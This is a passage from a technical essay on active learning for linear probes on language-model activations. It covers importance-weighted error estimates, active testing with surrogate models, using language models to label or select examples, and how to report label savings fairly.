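where q is the probability with which the rule chose that example at that moment. If the choice was uniform, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, the weight is roughly 1/(Nq). In the example above, each borderline example has q = 0.5/100 and a weight of 0.2, and each clear one has q = 0.5/900 and a weight of 1.8. The corrected error rate is

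0.5 × 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.8 = 0.058,

which is the true value.

This only works if every example left in the pool has some chance of being picked, which rules out always taking the highest-scoring one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either occasionally picking at random, as in step 5 of the procedure, or drawing each example with a probability that rises with its score.

Occasional random picks meet the theorem's conditions but help little in practice here. In a pool of 100,000, the top-scoring example is drawn with probability q of about 0.8 and has a weight near 0, while a random pick has q = 0.000002 and a weight near 5. The corrected estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the roughly six random picks, and is about as imprecise as an estimate from six labels. Drawing every example with a graded probability spreads the weights more evenly.

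The weights also don't correct for overfitting. A probe can fit all 60 of its training labels perfectly, and its weighted error on them would then be zero, so the test examples have to stay out of training. AUROC is an average over pairs of examples, so one can weight each pair by the product of its two examples' weights and divide by the total weight of all pairs, which makes the estimate approximately unbiased.

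Whether to use the weights in training is a separate decision. Training with them improved a linear regression with very few parameters, but it left the performance of neural networks with about 80,000 parameters unchanged or made it slightly worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) repeats the likely explanation that choosing difficult examples makes the average loss look too high, overfitting makes it look too low, and the two biases partly cancel. A probe with 4,097 parameters trained on 60 labels is linear, but it overfits as easily as a large network, so it is probably better to train it without the weights.

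### Choosing the test examples

The same weights make it possible to choose test examples deliberately. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the surrogate, to predict the true labels. It draws test examples with probability proportional to the tested model's loss, as estimated by the surrogate, then weights the results. On image classifiers, this needed about a quarter as many test labels as random sampling for the easier datasets and about half as many for CIFAR-100.

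A good rule for choosing training examples can be a bad one for choosing test examples. BALD avoids examples whose labels are inherently uncertain, but the classifier will make mistakes on such examples in use, so a test has to include those mistakes. In Kossen and colleagues' comparison, BALD's measure did worse than plain entropy for choosing test examples.

The surrogate should differ from the model under test. With only 250 training images, choosing test examples by a standard network's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing them at random, because the network was confident about some of its mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler model, worked best as the surrogate, apparently because it made different mistakes. For a probe, the surrogate could be a prompted language model.

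Sampling in proportion to the expected loss is not ideal when the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong. In the example with 100 borderline and 900 clear examples, 40 random test labels estimate the error rate with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to the true error probabilities also gives 3.7 points, because the occasional mistake on a clear example gets a large weight. Sampling in proportion to the square root of those probabilities gives 2.9 points. Kossen and colleagues reported median squared errors, which rare bad estimates barely affect, so their savings may partly reflect the choice of measure.

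For a reasonably common concept, labeling 40 random test examples is simpler than active testing, and the developer can reuse the labels to test any later probe. Active testing is more attractive for a rare concept, because a random test sample would include almost no positives.

### Letting a model do some of the work

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe on 500 pairs of replies, each labelled with the reply a person preferred. They used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and fine-tuned the language model on the result. They compared this with fine-tuning directly on the 500 original pairs, which came from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about an assistant's replies. For four of the five language models tested, the version trained on probe labels won more comparisons than it lost. For Qwen3-14B, it won 47% and lost 29%. Direct fine-tuning needed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500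 human labels to perform as well.

The probe labels were poor, agreeing with the human labels only 57–62% of the time, though people agree with each other on only about 63% of such pairs. Another language model judged nearly all the comparisons in the evaluation, although the paper itself argues that such judges have preferences of their own. The paper acknowledges this weakness, and a small check with four human annotators found an effect in the same direction.

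This method wouldn't help to train a better linear probe on the same activations, because the second probe would learn to imitate the first, including its mistakes. It helps when the labels are used to train a model that can learn something the probe can't, such as a classifier that reads the text. But if the probe had confused weapons with harm, the classifier would be trained on 50,000 labels that reflect the same confusion. The method may also need too many labels to start with, since the fine-tuned models started to improve noticeably only when the probe had more than 100 labelled pairs.

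Language models can also replace the human labellers, but how well this works depends on whose judgement the labels should reflect. On HH-RLHF, the five language models that Galatolo and Beloucif tested as judges agreed with people 47–51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3-14B agreed with the labels in another dataset, Nectar, 90% of the time, but GPT-4 produced those labels, so this result shows agreement between language models. More capable current models may do better on both datasets.

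A developer can check such a labeller against the test set. If a language model's labels match people's on 36 of the 40 test examples, the true rate of agreement is probably between 76% and 97%. If that is good enough and the labels cost almost nothing, the language model can label the whole pool, so there is little reason to choose examples. People's limited time is then best used to check examples where the probe and the language model disagree.

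The third way to use a language model is to let it choose the examples and leave the labelling to people. Bayer, Lutz and Reuter (2026), in *ActiveLLM*, showed GPT-4 about 200 unlabelled texts and asked it to reason step by step and pick 32. This method needs no trained classifier, so it avoids the cold start. On posts about cybersecurity threats, BERT classifiers trained on the chosen examples averaged an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.68 when trained on random examples. Including the labelling guidelines in the prompt raised the score to 0.73. On film reviews, the gain in accuracy was 17 percentage points.

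The advantage lasted until about 100 labels, after which the method did about as well as random sampling. Using GPT-4's first 50 picks as a starting set also improved two uncertainty rules, but not BALD or a clustering rule.

These gains may be exaggerated. For the standard benchmarks, including the film reviews, Bayer and colleagues shuffled each dataset once and repeated only the training, so the random baseline was a single draw of 32 examples. GPT-4 had probably also seen those public datasets. Still, the method suits a probe's first batch because the language model, unlike activation clustering, can be told what the concept is and which lookalikes to vary. Two hundred long conversations make a very long prompt, though, and GPT-4 chose worse examples from 300 texts than from 200. Newer models can probably handle more.

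### How to report a saving fairly

A study that claims to save labels should count every label, including those used for testing. If 40 chosen training labels work as well as 60 random ones, the saving is a third. If each method also needs 40 test labels, the totals are 80 and 100, and the saving is a fifth. The saving in time could disappear if chosen examples take longer to label, since 40 labels at three minutes each take as long as 60 at two minutes.

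The random baseline needs the same care as the selection rule. Jukić and Šnajder show how much this can matter. They trained BERT to sort questions into six types and scored each method by its average F1 over the whole learning curve.

| Training method | Random | Best selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning | 0.706 | 0.749 |
| Longer, with adaptation to the task and early stopping | 0.925 | 0.940 |

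Better training improved the random baseline by 0.219, while the best selection rule added only 0.043 or 0.015. Comparing a well-trained active learner with a poorly trained random baseline would attribute a gain of 0.234 to selection, even though 0.219 of it came from training.

Each comparison should also use the same starting examples, test set and random seeds for both methods. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 0.028. If sharing these conditions gives the two methods' runs a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.014, and a quarter as many runs give the same precision. Reporting the average difference with its spread is more useful than counting how often each method wins.

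Margatina and Aletras warn that simulations of active learning can benefit from labels a developer wouldn't have. Researchers run these simulations on datasets that are already labelled, and they often begin with a balanced starting set, which a developer with an unlabelled pool couldn't draw. Published datasets may also have lost their ambiguous examples during cleaning. The measured saving could therefore be too high or too low, because a balanced start makes selection easier while a clean, uniform pool leaves a selection rule less to gain.

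The test data should include examples that differ from those in the pool, such as conversations from a later month or another product. A random split of one dataset tends to give optimistic scores, and a selection rule that helps on data like the pool may not help on the traffic the probe will monitor.

A further test is to reuse the labelled examples with another model. Labelled examples often outlast the classifier that selected them, and Margatina and Aletras cite work in which examples chosen by one type of network were worse than random examples for training another type. This matters for probes because a developer who replaces the language model has to train a new probe on new activations. If the old examples are worse than random ones for training the new probe, then choosing them actively saved labelling only for the first probe.
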